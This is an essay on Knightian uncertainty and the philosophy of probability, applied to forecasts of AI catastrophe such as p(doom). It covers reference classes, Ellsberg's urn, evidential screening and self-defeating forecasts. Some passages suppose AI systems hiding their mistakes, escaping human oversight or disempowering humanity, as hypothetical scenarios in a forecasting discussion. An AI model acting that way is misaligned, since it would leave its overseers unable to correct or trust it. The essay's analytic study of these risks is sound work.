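# Knightian uncertainty and how to state AI forecasts when probabilities are not well defined

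## Risk, uncertainty and what a probability means

Knightian uncertainty is uncertainty that no agreed method can express as a probability. It is named after the American economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 used "risk" for hazards whose probabilities people can calculate or estimate from past frequencies, such as those an insurer can price, and "uncertainty" for everything else, including business gambles that nobody can price. The distinction now also comes up in arguments about AI forecasts. Forecasters asked whether AI will cause a catastrophe this century have no past cases to count and no tested theory to calculate from. Some people give a probability anyway, and others reply that the number is meaningless. The two sides often mean different things by "probability", and the main interpretations of the word are about a century old.

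### Knight's three cases

Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, tried to explain profit and argued that there should be none in a business where everyone knows the odds. In his example, a steady share of a champagne maker's bottles bursts every year, so the maker treats the loss as a cost, like labour or glass, and includes it in the price. Fire insurance does the same for building owners by pooling many buildings so that the total loss becomes predictable. If chance losses like these can be treated as ordinary costs, profit and ruin must come from a kind of uncertainty that pooling cannot remove.

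To say what that sort is, he sorted probability judgements by how people arrive at them.

*A priori* probability comes from calculation. A perfect die has six equal faces, so the chance of a six is one in six. Knight thought it would be ridiculous to throw the die a few hundred thousand times to find this out.

Statistical probability comes from counting. An insurer can use the number of buildings that burned in a city in earlier years to estimate what share will burn next year, which nobody could work out from first principles. That estimate describes the buildings as a group. Knight doubted that anyone would confidently say that a particular building's chance of burning on a particular day "really" has some definite value.

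Knight uses the term "estimates" for cases where neither method works. His example is a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory. The manufacturer works through the figures as well as he can, but he still has to make a judgement. He can't calculate how likely that judgement is to be wrong, because there are no equally likely outcomes to reason from, like the faces of a die, and too few similar decisions to tabulate.

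Knight stressed that people do make probability judgements in cases like the manufacturer's, though he is sometimes cited as if he had held that nothing can be said about them. In his account, the manufacturer estimates how the expansion will turn out and also how far he can trust that estimate. What he does next depends on the second estimate as much as on the first. Knight objected to treating the resulting fraction as a measurement. It has the same form as the one in six for the die, but he wrote that speaking of it as an objective probability was "fatally misleading".

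Knight also conceded, in a point his later admirers tend to leave out, that whether uncertainty is measurable makes no difference to conduct when only a single isolated case is at issue. The person turns his opinion into a fraction and feels about it as he would about any other odds. The distinction matters in practice because cases usually come in groups, and only measurable uncertainties reliably cancel out across a group. Knight could think of just one sort of decision that a sensible person would treat as truly isolated, one that stakes his whole fortune or his life. If he was right, the distinction makes the least difference to what people should do when everything is at stake, which is a problem for anyone who cites Knight as a reason to ignore estimates of catastrophe.

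Townsend and co-authors (2024) read Knight more radically. They take his true uncertainty to be about what is possible at all, and statistical uncertainty to be about what actually happens and how often. On this reading, the manufacturer cannot list the possible outcomes, let alone give their odds. Knight does mention events so revolutionary that failing to foresee them hardly counts as an error of judgement. But most of his chapter is about the lack of comparable cases, and most later writers have used "uncertainty" in that sense.

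### Reference classes and base rates

Past cases can be more or less similar to the one being forecast. The set that a forecaster treats as similar is the *reference class*, and the *base rate* is how often the event happened within that class. Suppose that 40 of a city's 10,000 wooden houses burned last year, a base rate of 0.4%. If 1,000 of those houses stand near a foundry and 12 of them burned, the base rate for houses near the foundry is 1.2%. An owner whose house is near the foundry can truthfully quote either figure, since the house belongs to both classes. Most people would prefer the narrower class here, but each time the class is narrowed, there are fewer cases to count.

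A badly chosen reference class can mislead. Knight repeats a textbook example in which American soldiers in the Philippines had a lower death rate than the general population of the United States. This does not show that the Philippines were a healthy posting, because the general population includes the very young and the very old, and an army does not.

Knight thought a forecaster could not escape the problem by making the class perfectly uniform. If men were exactly alike and in exactly the same circumstances, either all or none of them would die in any given period, and there would be no probability left. Nothing is wholly unique either, and in Knight's words it is "always possible to form classes if the bars are let down". Someone could count how many factory extensions in general have succeeded, but Knight found it hard to imagine anybody staking money on the answer.

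Knight was more interested in another way of forming a class, which is to group one person's past judgements, whatever their subject. If a manager has usually been right about markets, staff and machinery, that history, which modern forecasters would call a track record, is evidence about his next opinion even when its subject is new. Some of what looks like pure uncertainty can then be treated statistically, but only as far as skill in one field carries over to another.

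Another pair of terms gets mixed up with Knight's. *Aleatory* uncertainty comes from randomness in a process, and *epistemic* uncertainty from lack of knowledge about it. Knight described the contrast without using either word. One man knows only that an urn contains red balls and black balls. Another knows that there are three red balls for every black one. The better-informed man is unsure only about the draw. The other is unsure about the draw and about the mixture as well, and if he had to bet he would have to treat the colours as even. (Whether any randomness would survive complete knowledge is an old quarrel. A strict determinist regards even dice as a case of ignorance. Knight sided with real indeterminacy.)

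Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty depends on whether people have a method for reaching a probability, wherever their ignorance comes from. Epistemic uncertainty can therefore be risk in Knight's sense. If someone tosses a fair coin and covers it with a cup, nothing random is left, but everybody still agrees that the probability of heads is one half. Random events can also be uncertain in Knight's sense. How a drawing pin of some new shape falls is as random as the fall of a coin, but there is no agreed figure for how often it lands point up until somebody throws it a few hundred times. Whether anything lives under the ice of Jupiter's moon Europa is both epistemic and uncertain in Knight's sense, because the answer is already fixed but its probability has no agreed figure.

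### Keynes on probabilities without numbers

John Maynard Keynes published his own account of probability in the same year as Knight, and it went further. For Keynes, a probability is a logical relation between evidence and a conclusion. It is the degree to which the evidence justifies believing the conclusion. He saw no reason why every probability should have a numerical value, and he thought that some pairs of probabilities could not even be ranked.

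Keynes thought that some probabilities can be ranked but not measured, and that others cannot even be ranked. When an expert is deciding whether a certain painter made an unsigned picture, each mark typical of that painter makes the attribution more probable, but it would be odd to say that a mark makes it twice as probable. In another of his examples, three sets of experiments each support a general claim. One set contains more experiments, another varies the irrelevant conditions more carefully, and the third supports a claim of wider scope. Keynes held that no claim is more probable than another and that they are not equally probable either. He thought the same could happen on an ordinary walk, when the barometer is high but the clouds are black. There is not always a rational basis for judging whether rain is more likely than not, so one may as well decide arbitrarily whether to take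 an umbrella.

Keynes took another illustration from the English courts. A woman had entered a beauty competition that drew 6,000 photographs. She reached the last 50, who were competing for 12 prizes, and then lost her chance through the organiser's breach of duty. The defence argued that the chance had no calculable value because it depended so much on the organiser's personal taste. The Court of Appeal disagreed, and one of its judges put the average chance at about one in four, from 12 prizes among 50 women. Keynes accepted this as rough justice, but pointed out that the judge could calculate this figure only by ignoring that the woman had come top of her district, which improved her chances by an amount nobody could state.

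Keynes also rejected the idea that the right number existed but nobody knew it. He held that a probability is relative to a particular body of evidence. If new evidence makes a number possible, that number is the probability given the new evidence, not a hidden value that the old evidence had all along. Anyone who speaks of the "true" probability of a one-off event has to answer this argument.

Sixteen years later, Keynes applied the idea to investment in *The General Theory of Employment* (1937), an article defending his book on the same subject. He ranked examples by how uncertain they were. Roulette was not uncertain in his sense, life expectancy was only slightly uncertain, and the weather was moderately uncertain. He wrote "We simply do not know" about the most uncertain examples, which were the prospect of a European war, the price of copper twenty years ahead, and how soon a new invention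 would become obsolete.

Investors have to act even when they don't know the probabilities, so they behave as if they did. According to Keynes, they assume that the future will resemble the present more than experience warrants, trust that current prices already reflect the prospects correctly, and copy one another. The resulting opinions can look settled for years and then change violently, because they have little basis. If forecasters have been looking at one another's forecasts, their agreement is therefore weak evidence that they know anything.

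### Probability as a betting rate

The main reply to Keynes came from Frank Ramsey, a young Cambridge philosopher and mathematician. Ramsey (1922) reviewed Keynes's *A Treatise on Probability* and thought it exaggerated the difficulty of assigning numbers to probabilities. His larger complaint, spelled out in *Truth and Probability* (Ramsey 1926), was that Keynes's logical relations do not seem to exist. Ramsey could not perceive them, and he suspected that other people could not either, because they knew the general laws of probability but agreed so little about which relation held in any given case.

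He proposed to start instead from how strongly people believe things. A theory of probability can then describe how those strengths of belief ought to be related. A person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1, is a *credence*. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti reached a similar view independently, and the American statistician Leonard Savage turned it into a full theory of decision in 1954.

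One simple way to measure a credence is by the price a person thinks is fair for a bet. If a ticket pays $1 if it rains tomorrow, and a woman would as willingly buy it as sell it at 30 cents, her credence in rain is 0.3. Savage used choices between gambles instead of prices. He showed that if someone's choices obey seven conditions, exactly one set of probabilities fits them, and the person acts as though she were averaging the value of the outcomes, weighted by those probabilities.

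On this view, Knight's three cases all produce the same kind of number. The manufacturer can name a fair price for a ticket on the factory expansion, just as he can for a ticket on the die, even without similar cases to compare it with. Knight might not have objected much, since he had suggested that "subjective probability" could serve as a name for uncertainty. The disagreement is about what the number is useful for.

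Prices also give a reason for credences to obey the rules of probability. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that guarantees one side a loss. In the example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, a man has a credence of 0.51 in a claim and 0.51 in its denial, so he will pay 51 cents for a $1 ticket on each. A bookmaker sells him both for $1.02, exactly one pays out, and he loses two cents. If his credences were both 0.40, the bookmaker would buy both tickets from him for 80 cents, and he would lose 20 cents because he would have to pay out $1. He avoids a guaranteed loss only if the two credences add up to 1.

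A bet costs *qS* and returns *S* if the claim is true, so the buyer either gains *S* − *qS* or loses *qS*. The number *q* is the betting quotient, and on the betting account it is the buyer's credence. *Dutch Book Arguments* states the general result that a bookmaker can build a set of bets at someone's betting quotients that is certain to lose money for one side if and only if those quotients break a rule of the probability calculus. Philosophers call credences that obey the rules *coherent*.

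Ramsey mentioned this point only in passing, and scholars still disagree about what he meant it to show, according to Vineberg (2016), in *Dutch Book Arguments*. A betting policy that loses for certain is a bad policy, but it takes a further step to conclude that the beliefs behind it are faulty. The argument also assumes that each person has a single price at which she will take either side of a bet. A woman who would pay at most 30 cents for the rain ticket, and sell it for no less than 50, has no such price. Her prices describe a range of probabilities, and she need not lose anything for certain.

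The argument also doesn't determine which number to choose. Someone who gives an AI catastrophe a credence of 0.01 and its absence 0.99 is coherent, and so is someone who gives them 0.90 and 0.10, because no bookmaker can construct bets that guarantee either person a loss. Where evidence is plentiful, we can usually expect people who start far apart to converge as they learn from it, but coherence alone does not supply the evidence. Although the betting account establishes that a person can have a probability for anything, two reasonable people may still have different ones. Knight used "uncertainty" for cases where they have no agreed way to settle the difference.

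Ramsey was more cautious about measurement than some of his successors. He said that a degree of belief, like a time interval in Einstein's physics, has no exact value until someone specifies how to measure it. He thought the different ways of measuring a belief agree well enough for most purposes, though the discrepancies are glaring for some beliefs.

### Ellsberg's urn

Daniel Ellsberg found a case where the betting method fails. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in a proportion the player doesn't know. One ball is drawn, and the player chooses between bets on its color that each pay $100 if won.

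| Bet | Wins if the ball is | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| A | red | 1/3 |
| B | black | anywhere from 0 to 2/3 |
| C | red or yellow | anywhere from 1/3 to 1 |
| D | black or yellow | 2/3 |

Most people choose A over B, and D over C. Each choice looks sensible on its own, but no single set of probabilities can produce both. If *r*, *b* and *y* are the player's credences in red, black and yellow, preferring A to B means that *r* is greater than *b*, and preferring D to C means that *b* + *y* is greater than *r* + *y*. Subtracting *y* from both sides makes *b* greater than *r*, which contradicts the first preference. The player's attitude to money cannot explain the contradiction, because every bet pays either $100 or nothing.

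A player who followed Savage would probably reason that she has no reason to think black more likely than yellow, give each colour a probability of one third, and be indifferent between the two bets in each pair. Most people instead pick the bet with known odds both times. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) concluded that nobody can infer meaningful probabilities from such choices, even approximately. He considered the players' behaviour "deliberate and orderly" rather than confused, and a simple rule that gives extra weight to the worst case reproduces it. He also met a minority who preferred the unknown odds both times, and he considered them no less reasonable.

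Critics who call the common choices a mistake start from one of Savage's conditions, the sure-thing principle. Under this principle, if two bets pay the same amount when a yellow ball is drawn, that outcome should not affect the choice between them. A and B both pay nothing on yellow, and C and D both pay $100. Without the yellow outcomes, the choice between C and D is the same as the choice between A and B, so someone who picks A should also pick C.

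The decision theorist Howard Raiffa sharpened this by having the player toss a fair coin before the draw. Under one plan, heads gives her bet A and tails gives her bet D. Under the other, heads gives her B and tails gives her C. Since she prefers A to B and D to C, she ought to prefer the first plan, which gives her the bet she prefers however the coin lands. But under the first plan, a red ball wins only on heads, and a black or yellow ball only on tails. Under the second, a black ball wins only on heads, and a red or yellow ball only on tails. Whatever ball is drawn, each plan has exactly a one-half chance of winning $100, so her preferences favour one of two equivalent plans.

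Ellsberg answered that the coin changes the problem, and his answer has some merit. Before the toss, the coin cancels out the unknown mixture, so a player who dislikes unknown odds can be indifferent between the plans. Once the coin has landed, she faces unknown odds again and her preference returns. But this defence requires her to give up a principle that sounds almost undeniable, namely that if one plan is better however the coin lands, it is better before the toss. People who find the principle compelling side with Raiffa, while those who find the original choices compelling usually side with Ellsberg.

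Another objection accepts that people make these choices but disputes why. Dillow (2026), in *On ambiguity*, reports a suggestion by Daniel Chen and Martin Schonger that players dislike betting against somebody who knows more than they do, and whoever filled the urn knows the mixture. Dillow doubts this because investors eagerly buy newly listed shares from sellers who know far more about the company. That shows that people sometimes ignore such a disadvantage, but they may still care about it when betting on the urn. If Chen and Schonger are right, the urn is poor evidence about questions where nobody knows the answer.

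Ellsberg gathered his evidence informally, by putting hypothetical choices to colleagues and seminar audiences and giving them time to change their minds. Laboratory experiments in the 1960s and 1970s repeatedly found the same pattern. Ellsberg's colleagues were an unusual sample, however, because they included many of the people who had built the theory. The economist Paul Samuelson kept to Savage's conditions. Raiffa broke them, felt guilty, and went back to his analysis. When Ellsberg tried the problem on Savage in 1958, Savage broke his own conditions and stood by his choices. He later admitted in private that his assumptions might be unsatisfactory, but said he did not know how to build a mathematical theory on more realistic ones. Such theories appeared in the 1980s, and some of them replace the single probability with a set of probabilities.

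## Why the probability of an AI outcome is hard to define

The player in front of Ellsberg's urn is missing only one fact, the number of black balls. She knows the possible colours and what each one pays, and anyone could find the number by emptying the urn. People estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe are missing much more. They have no similar cases to count, and their evidence may fit rival theories equally well. They often disagree about what would qualify as a catastrophe, and they cannot list all the ways one could happen. The outcome also depends on what people do in the meantime, which the forecast itself sometimes influences.

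### No past cases and no tested theory

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) write in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster has basically three ways to persuade a sceptic that a probability is right. Their categories, which closely follow Knight's, are inductive estimates, based on past cases; deductive estimates, based on a trusted model of how something works; and subjective estimates, based on the forecaster's own judgement.

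Car insurers estimate a driver's risk from the records of past drivers. The estimate might change by 20% or so depending on which drivers they choose as the comparison group, or reference class, and insurers can tolerate that. Choosing a reference class is harder in politics. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, has pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro had no precedent in 2015 but could still count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For human extinction through AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with many deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these can be used to judge the main things a forecaster needs to know, which are whether anyone can build a superintelligent AI (one far more capable than people) and whether they would lose control of it. But they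 also say that the lack of a reference class is a matter of degree, which seems inconsistent with rejecting these comparisons outright. It is surely somewhat reassuring that earlier technologies did not end the world, but nobody can say how reassuring, because AI may come to outthink its makers.

Even a long record of smaller disasters may not give a reliable probability for a much larger one. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal uses a published analysis of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years. The death tolls follow a regular curve, with bigger attacks rarer by a steady factor. Extending the curve to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism in the next 50 years, a number that titotal advises readers not to take very seriously. The data cover about three orders of magnitude and the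 extrapolation covers another seven, so a slight downward bend in the curve would reduce the answer by a factor of a thousand or more. AI has caused too few deaths to fit even a curve like this, and data on those deaths would be about today's systems, while the worry is about later ones.

Asteroid forecasts also extrapolate from small events to large ones, but physics supports that extrapolation. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how the frequency of impacts depends on their energy. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them estimate how much energy would raise enough dust to ruin farming worldwide. They can therefore put a probability on an impact that nobody has ever seen. An unprecedented event can have an agreed probability if there is a tested theory of what produces it. For AI, some researchers have tried to calculate how much computing power a human-level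 system would need by assuming that it must match the brain. Narayanan and Kapoor find that assumption far shakier than anything in the asteroid work, and the assumption has no bearing on whether people would keep control.

Engineers can also estimate the probability of an accident that has not happened by breaking it down into smaller failures, putting a probability on each and combining them. The Reactor Safety Study, which American nuclear regulators published in 1975, did this for reactor disasters. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop of 22 experts to examine what stops people from doing the same for AI. The main obstacle is that the method needs a list of the ways the system can fail, and nobody can complete that list for a general-purpose system used in open-ended settings. Specialists also have not agreed which kind of diagram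 suits which kind of AI risk.

Laboratory tests fill only part of the gap. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) points out that watching a system in the lab is unlikely to settle how it will behave elsewhere, or among users and other AI systems. It also describes uncertainty about advanced AI as largely epistemic. That alone would be no more of an obstacle than it is for the covered coin, but for advanced AI there is also no agreed method for assigning a probability.

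That leaves subjective estimates, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They argue that such an estimate still needs an inductive or deductive basis, and that calling it subjective only excuses the forecaster from showing that basis. They conclude that governments should not base policy on these numbers. Ramsey would have accepted the numbers as credences, but coherence alone cannot show which of two forecasters to trust.

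### Evidence that fits both theories

Forecasters who start from different guesses may come to agree with experience, and Bayes' rule describes how this should happen. A forecaster's odds on one theory against another, after seeing some evidence, equal her earlier odds multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the evidence under the first theory divided by its probability under the second. If the ratio is far from 1, people with very different starting odds soon end up close to each other, but if it is 1, their odds don't change.

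*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the probability of an AI catastrophe is not canonical. It calls a probability canonical if it stays stable across reasonable scientific frameworks given the available evidence. The probability of an asteroid impact qualifies, because routine observations of orbits push everyone towards the same figure. For AI, a theory that predicts disaster and one that predicts a good outcome may fit the uneventful years so far about equally well. The likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence is under each theory, then stays near 1, so those years cannot help anyone choose between the theories. The post calls this *evidential screening*.

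Suppose that a dangerous model gives a 1% chance of catastrophe every year, and a safe model gives none. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe is 0.99^10, or about 0.904, under the dangerous model and 1 under the safe model. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.904, and someone with credence *c* in the dangerous model should update it to 0.904*c* / (0.904*c* + 1 − *c*) after ten such years. The calculation for a longer record uses a higher power of 0.99.

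| Quiet years | Credence in the dangerous model, starting from 50% | Starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 47.5% | 0.9% |
| 100 | 26.8% | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.00004% |

After ten years, the two people have hardly changed their estimates and disagree about as much as when they began. For the next decade, one would now forecast 4.5% and the other less than 0.1%.

With these two models, a thousand quiet years would nearly rule out the dangerous one, and even a person who started 99% sure of it would end below half a percent. The post is therefore wrong, for these models, to claim that the starting credences would still matter much after a thousand years of safe AI. The claim would hold only with a different dangerous model, in which the yearly chance is zero until AI passes some level of capability and then rises. Quiet years before that point have a probability of 1 under both models,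 so they leave the credences unchanged, however many there are.

Many people fear a catastrophe that would come only after AI systems pass some level of capability. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) notes that many of the proposed scenarios depend on capabilities that nobody has yet demonstrated. But once systems pass the level a theory states, years without a catastrophe start to count against it, and someone who then raises the level is protecting the theory from the evidence. Before that point, rival theories would be impossible to tell apart only if they agreed about everything else that happens on the way. If one predicts that systems will hide more of their mistakes as they improve, and the other predicts that training will remove this habit, experiments could separate them long before any catastrophe. The post acknowledges this and recommends that the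 two sides agree on such signs in advance.

Without that agreement, new evidence can even make people disagree more. In the post's example, a company releases a model that finds many unknown security flaws in software. Given their prior beliefs, someone who thinks AI capabilities are advancing faster than our ability to control them can reasonably conclude that catastrophe has become more likely, while someone who expects governments to act after a scare can reasonably conclude that it has become less likely.

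The post also tries to explain why starting credences differ so much, using an idea from the theory of computation. Suppose people give a theory less credence when stating it takes a longer computer program. The program's length depends on the programming language, and a worldview is like a language because it makes some futures easier to describe than others. If translating between two languages takes ten extra bits, a theory's starting credence can differ by a factor of up to 2¹⁰, or about a thousand. Averaging over many theories does not remove the difference when the change of language favours a whole family of them at once. The length of the translation limits the disagreement, so the post does not conclude that all numbers are equally good. It calls this length "massive" for the worldviews in the AI debate, but nobody has measured a worldview in bits, and the argument is better as an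 analogy than as an estimate of how much reasonable people can disagree.

Some writers think years without a catastrophe are even weaker evidence that the risk is low, because nobody would have survived to record one. They call the histories that nobody could have observed the *anthropic shadow*. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the anthropic shadow*, argues that no such bias arises. The dispute is about catastrophes that leave no witnesses, whereas a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would leave plenty of people to notice it.

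### Events without an agreed meaning

*P(doom)* informally means a person's credence that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), "doom" generally covers human extinction, the collapse of civilisation and the permanent disempowerment of humanity, though the exact definition varies. The choice of definition can affect the figure more than any evidence does. Suppose someone assigns 1% to extinction, 4% to a collapse with survivors, and 10% to a future in which people live on but never regain control of it. If these outcomes do not overlap, her p(doom) is 1%, 5% or 15%, depending on which of them she counts as doom.

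Sienicki and Sienicki treat the three outcomes separately because each needs its own argument. Showing that AI could wreck the world economy does not show that it could kill everybody, since people are widely scattered and some would adapt. Disempowerment could happen without a disaster, through many small decisions to delegate to AI, while people stayed alive and even prosperous.

More abstract definitions bring other difficulties. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) quotes one that covers the premature extinction of "Earth-originating intelligent life" or the drastic and permanent destruction of its potential. If machines replaced humanity and flourished, that might not count, because the machines would arguably be intelligent life from Earth. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves asks whether the definition should depend on how things turn out or on the prospects at the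 time of the event. If a war left survivors with a slim chance of rebuilding, a definition based on prospects would count it as a catastrophe immediately, while one based on outcomes would count it only if they failed to rebuild. A definition based on prospects may also refer to probabilities, in which case a forecaster who doubts that AI outcomes have definite probabilities will also doubt that the event is clearly defined.

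Forecasts of "permanent" loss are also hard to test. As the LessWrong post observes, a permanent loss is one where recovery never comes after some date, and no finite stretch of history can confirm that. Any test that ends after a limited time will therefore misjudge some futures. The post proves a theorem about how hard such errors are to remove, but the proof assumes that recovery always stays possible. In practice, the problem does not arise for human extinction, which is settled once the last person has died, or for any event defined by a death toll and a date.

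"AGI" (artificial general intelligence) has the same problem in a milder form. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about whether machines will reach parity with human intelligence before 2040. More than 1,300 forecasters gave an aggregate probability of 96%. The organisers made the question answerable by defining parity by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, which is narrower than the question's title. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the 96% on that definition but think it reveals little about whether AI will even replace workers.

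### Possibilities missing from the list

Some forecasters calculate the chance of a catastrophe from a list of what could prevent it. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) examines one such calculation, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne. In their model, humanity survives if any of four safeguards holds: technical obstacles stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, a ban stops it, powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying us, or people can reliably detect and disable the systems that would. If each safeguard has a 50% chance of failing once the ones before it have failed, the probability of catastrophe is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%.

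The list may be incomplete, which Grossi calls *state-space uncertainty*. The usual remedy is to add a catch-all entry for other ways to survive. If that entry also has an even chance, the probability of catastrophe halves from 6.25% to 3.125%. If it contains four separate safeguards, each with an even chance, the probability falls to 0.39%, a sixteenth of the original. Nobody knows how many safeguards the catch-all contains, so Grossi concludes that it probably supports neither a number nor a range for the probability of catastrophe. Additions to his list can only lower the figure because they are all ways to survive, but dangers that nobody has thought of would raise it.

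Grossi also finds that when he assigns equal chances out of ignorance, the result depends on how he divides the possibilities. Some methods of oversight use AI to watch AI, so they are useless if no AI has the right goals. When he counts these methods separately, the chance that oversight works falls from 50% to 25%, and the probability of catastrophe rises from 6.25% to about 9.4%, without any new evidence about the world. (He describes this rise as roughly a third, but it is a half.)

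Multiplying the probabilities of successive stages has misled forecasters on easier questions. As titotal recounts, the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination in 2015 by assuming he had an even chance of surviving each of six stages. Silver's mistake was probably to treat the stages as independent, since a candidate who survives several has a better than even chance of surviving the next. Jackson and colleagues report that most current AI risk models likewise treat their parameters as independent, with little justification. A model with ten parameters has 45 pairs that might be linked.

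In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) treat outcomes missing from the list as a problem beyond Knight's, much as Townsend and co-authors read Knight himself. They divide possible catastrophes into those that people have observed, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. Drug regulators may not know how often a new medicine will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage is and how to test for it. Analysts of advanced AI often cannot describe the harm. Carpenter and colleagues infer that probabilistic reasoning loses much of its meaning in such cases. That seems too strong for broad questions. "Will AI kill a tenth of humanity?" covers even the routes that nobody has imagined, and a person can have a credence about it, though she cannot calculate that credence by adding up the routes she knows.

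### Outcomes that depend on the response

Grossi uses the term *option uncertainty* for not knowing what will follow from a choice. In his example, governments and investors pulled back from nuclear power after the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, which arguably slowed the development of safer reactors and left the world running older ones. An alarming incident might likewise lead countries to restrict AI research. If a powerful system were developed anyway, the people overseeing it would be less prepared, and restrictions meant to reduce the risk would have increased it.

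Asteroids do not react to astronomers, so there is a natural baseline, which is the chance of an impact if nobody intervenes. Even so, titotal notes that there is no reliable way to estimate whether humanity would deflect a large one. AI has no such baseline, as a reader objected in a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. Without human activity, there would be no AI and no risk. One can try to imagine capabilities growing while safety work stands still, but nobody is heading for that future, because companies make their systems controllable as part of making them useful. Two people who agree about the technology may therefore give very different probabilities because one assumes a vigorous response and the other assumes none.

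Publishing a forecast can also change the risk it describes. Suppose that a government will act on any published probability above 10%, and that its action would cut the risk from 20% to 5%. Any figure above 10% would then lower the risk to 5%, and any other figure would leave it at 20%, so no figure the forecaster publishes can be correct. If the government responded gradually, doing slightly more for each extra percentage point, at least one figure would be correct, but to find it she would have to predict the government's response as well as the AI's behaviour. Bayesian networks, the diagrams modellers often use for such problems, do not help much. Jackson and colleagues point out that the standard form cannot represent feedback loops of this kind.

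### Benchmark scores and revenue

These problems are much less serious for near-term questions. For a company's revenue next year, or a score on a *benchmark* (a standard test for AI systems), past results show a trend, and the reference-class problem reduces to whether that trend will last. Forecasters learn the answer within months and can use it to tell the rival models apart, so evidential screening hardly matters. Narayanan and Kapoor think such milestones are more feasible to forecast, partly because forecasters can build a relevant track record.

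Vagueness affects revenue forecasts only slightly once the forecaster specifies the accounting figure, but it affects benchmark forecasts more. Participants in a workshop described by Jackson and colleagues complained that developers have no standard template for reporting results, which makes scores hard to compare. Possibilities the forecaster has overlooked are a minor problem for a score, which must lie between 0 and 100%, and a somewhat larger one for revenue, which an unforeseen merger or lawsuit could change. Human response matters most for benchmarks, since developers can train their systems towards a well-known test. A revenue forecast may be partly self-fulfilling if it attracts investors, but the effect within a year is usually small. The harder problems return when someone uses a score to draw conclusions about jobs or safety.

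### An analyst with two models

Suppose an analyst has to say whether AI will cause the deaths of at least 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. Her question has a number and a deadline, so it avoids the trouble with "doom" and "permanent", but people could still argue about "cause". For instance, if a nuclear war began after an AI system gave a false warning of attack, they would disagree about whether AI had caused the deaths.

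She has built two models. One assumes that developers will find and repair dangerous faults as their systems improve, and it gives a probability of 2%. The other assumes that human oversight will stop working once systems pass a level of ability that none has yet reached, and it gives 20%. Both fit everything that has happened so far, so she has no data to tell her how to weight them. The average is 11% if she weights them equally and 3.8% if she puts nine-tenths of the weight on the 2% model.

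## The case for and against giving a single number

The analyst could average her two models and report the result. Whether she should depends partly on whether she has a credence at all. Whether to publish the number is a separate question, because other people may read too much into it, and so is whether a government may use it to impose burdens on people who reject it. Someone can say yes to one of these and no to another. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor object only to basing public policy on AI forecasts, not to forecasting as an academic activity or as a help to private companies.

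### Whether a credence exists

One argument for giving a number is that anyone with power over AI already relies on a rough probability and may as well state it. They have to decide something, since doing nothing is also a decision, and a decision makes sense only if some outcomes are likely enough to justify it. Suppose a safety measure costs $1 billion and would certainly prevent a catastrophe costing $100 billion. On average it pays for itself if the probability of the catastrophe is above 1%, so a government that rejects it is acting as if the probability were lower. The philosopher Huw Price makes the general point in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023). The probabilities in risk management are often imprecise and contested, and people have to extract them from experts' qualitative judgements, but he sees no alternative to using them when a choice is unavoidable.

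A decision gives much less information than a stated probability, though. If the government decides by expected value, the refusal shows only that it puts the probability below 1%. If it doesn't, as most people in front of Ellsberg's urn don't, the refusal doesn't show even that. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* (2026), an essay against p(doom), adds that governments prepare for pandemics without an agreed probability for the next one. They can fund several approaches at once, start with cheap measures that are easy to reverse, and wait for milestones before spending more. But pandemics are an easier case than AI because they have happened many times, and somebody still has to decide how much to spend.

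Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, defends giving probabilities for one-off events on the grounds that good ones are useful. In *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, he imagines that Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters, gives a 17% chance that Joe Biden will be impeached. Events to which the team gives a 17% chance happen about 17% of the time. Other good forecasters would reach a similar figure, and it would change sensibly with the news. An oil trader who relied on it would do better over the years than one who used random numbers. If someone insists that 17% is not really the chance of impeachment, Alexander is happy to call it a "shmrobability" and use it the same way.

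Cosmos Institute replies that forecasters earn this trust on questions with short deadlines and plenty of precedents, where they can learn from their mistakes. Nobody has a record like that on human extinction. This is a good objection to how Alexander extends his argument. In the same sentence as the 17%, he gives a 20% chance that AI will destroy all humans before 2100, but nobody has shown that the 20% has any of the properties that make the 17% useful. He does concede that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly than those about impeachment.

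The essay also makes the broader claim that p(doom) cannot be wrong. Someone who says 30% can point to the other 70% if AI turns out well, and to the 30% if it turns out badly. But the same is true of a 30% chance of rain tomorrow. We can test weather forecasters because they make thousands of forecasts, so the problem with p(doom) is again the lack of a track record.

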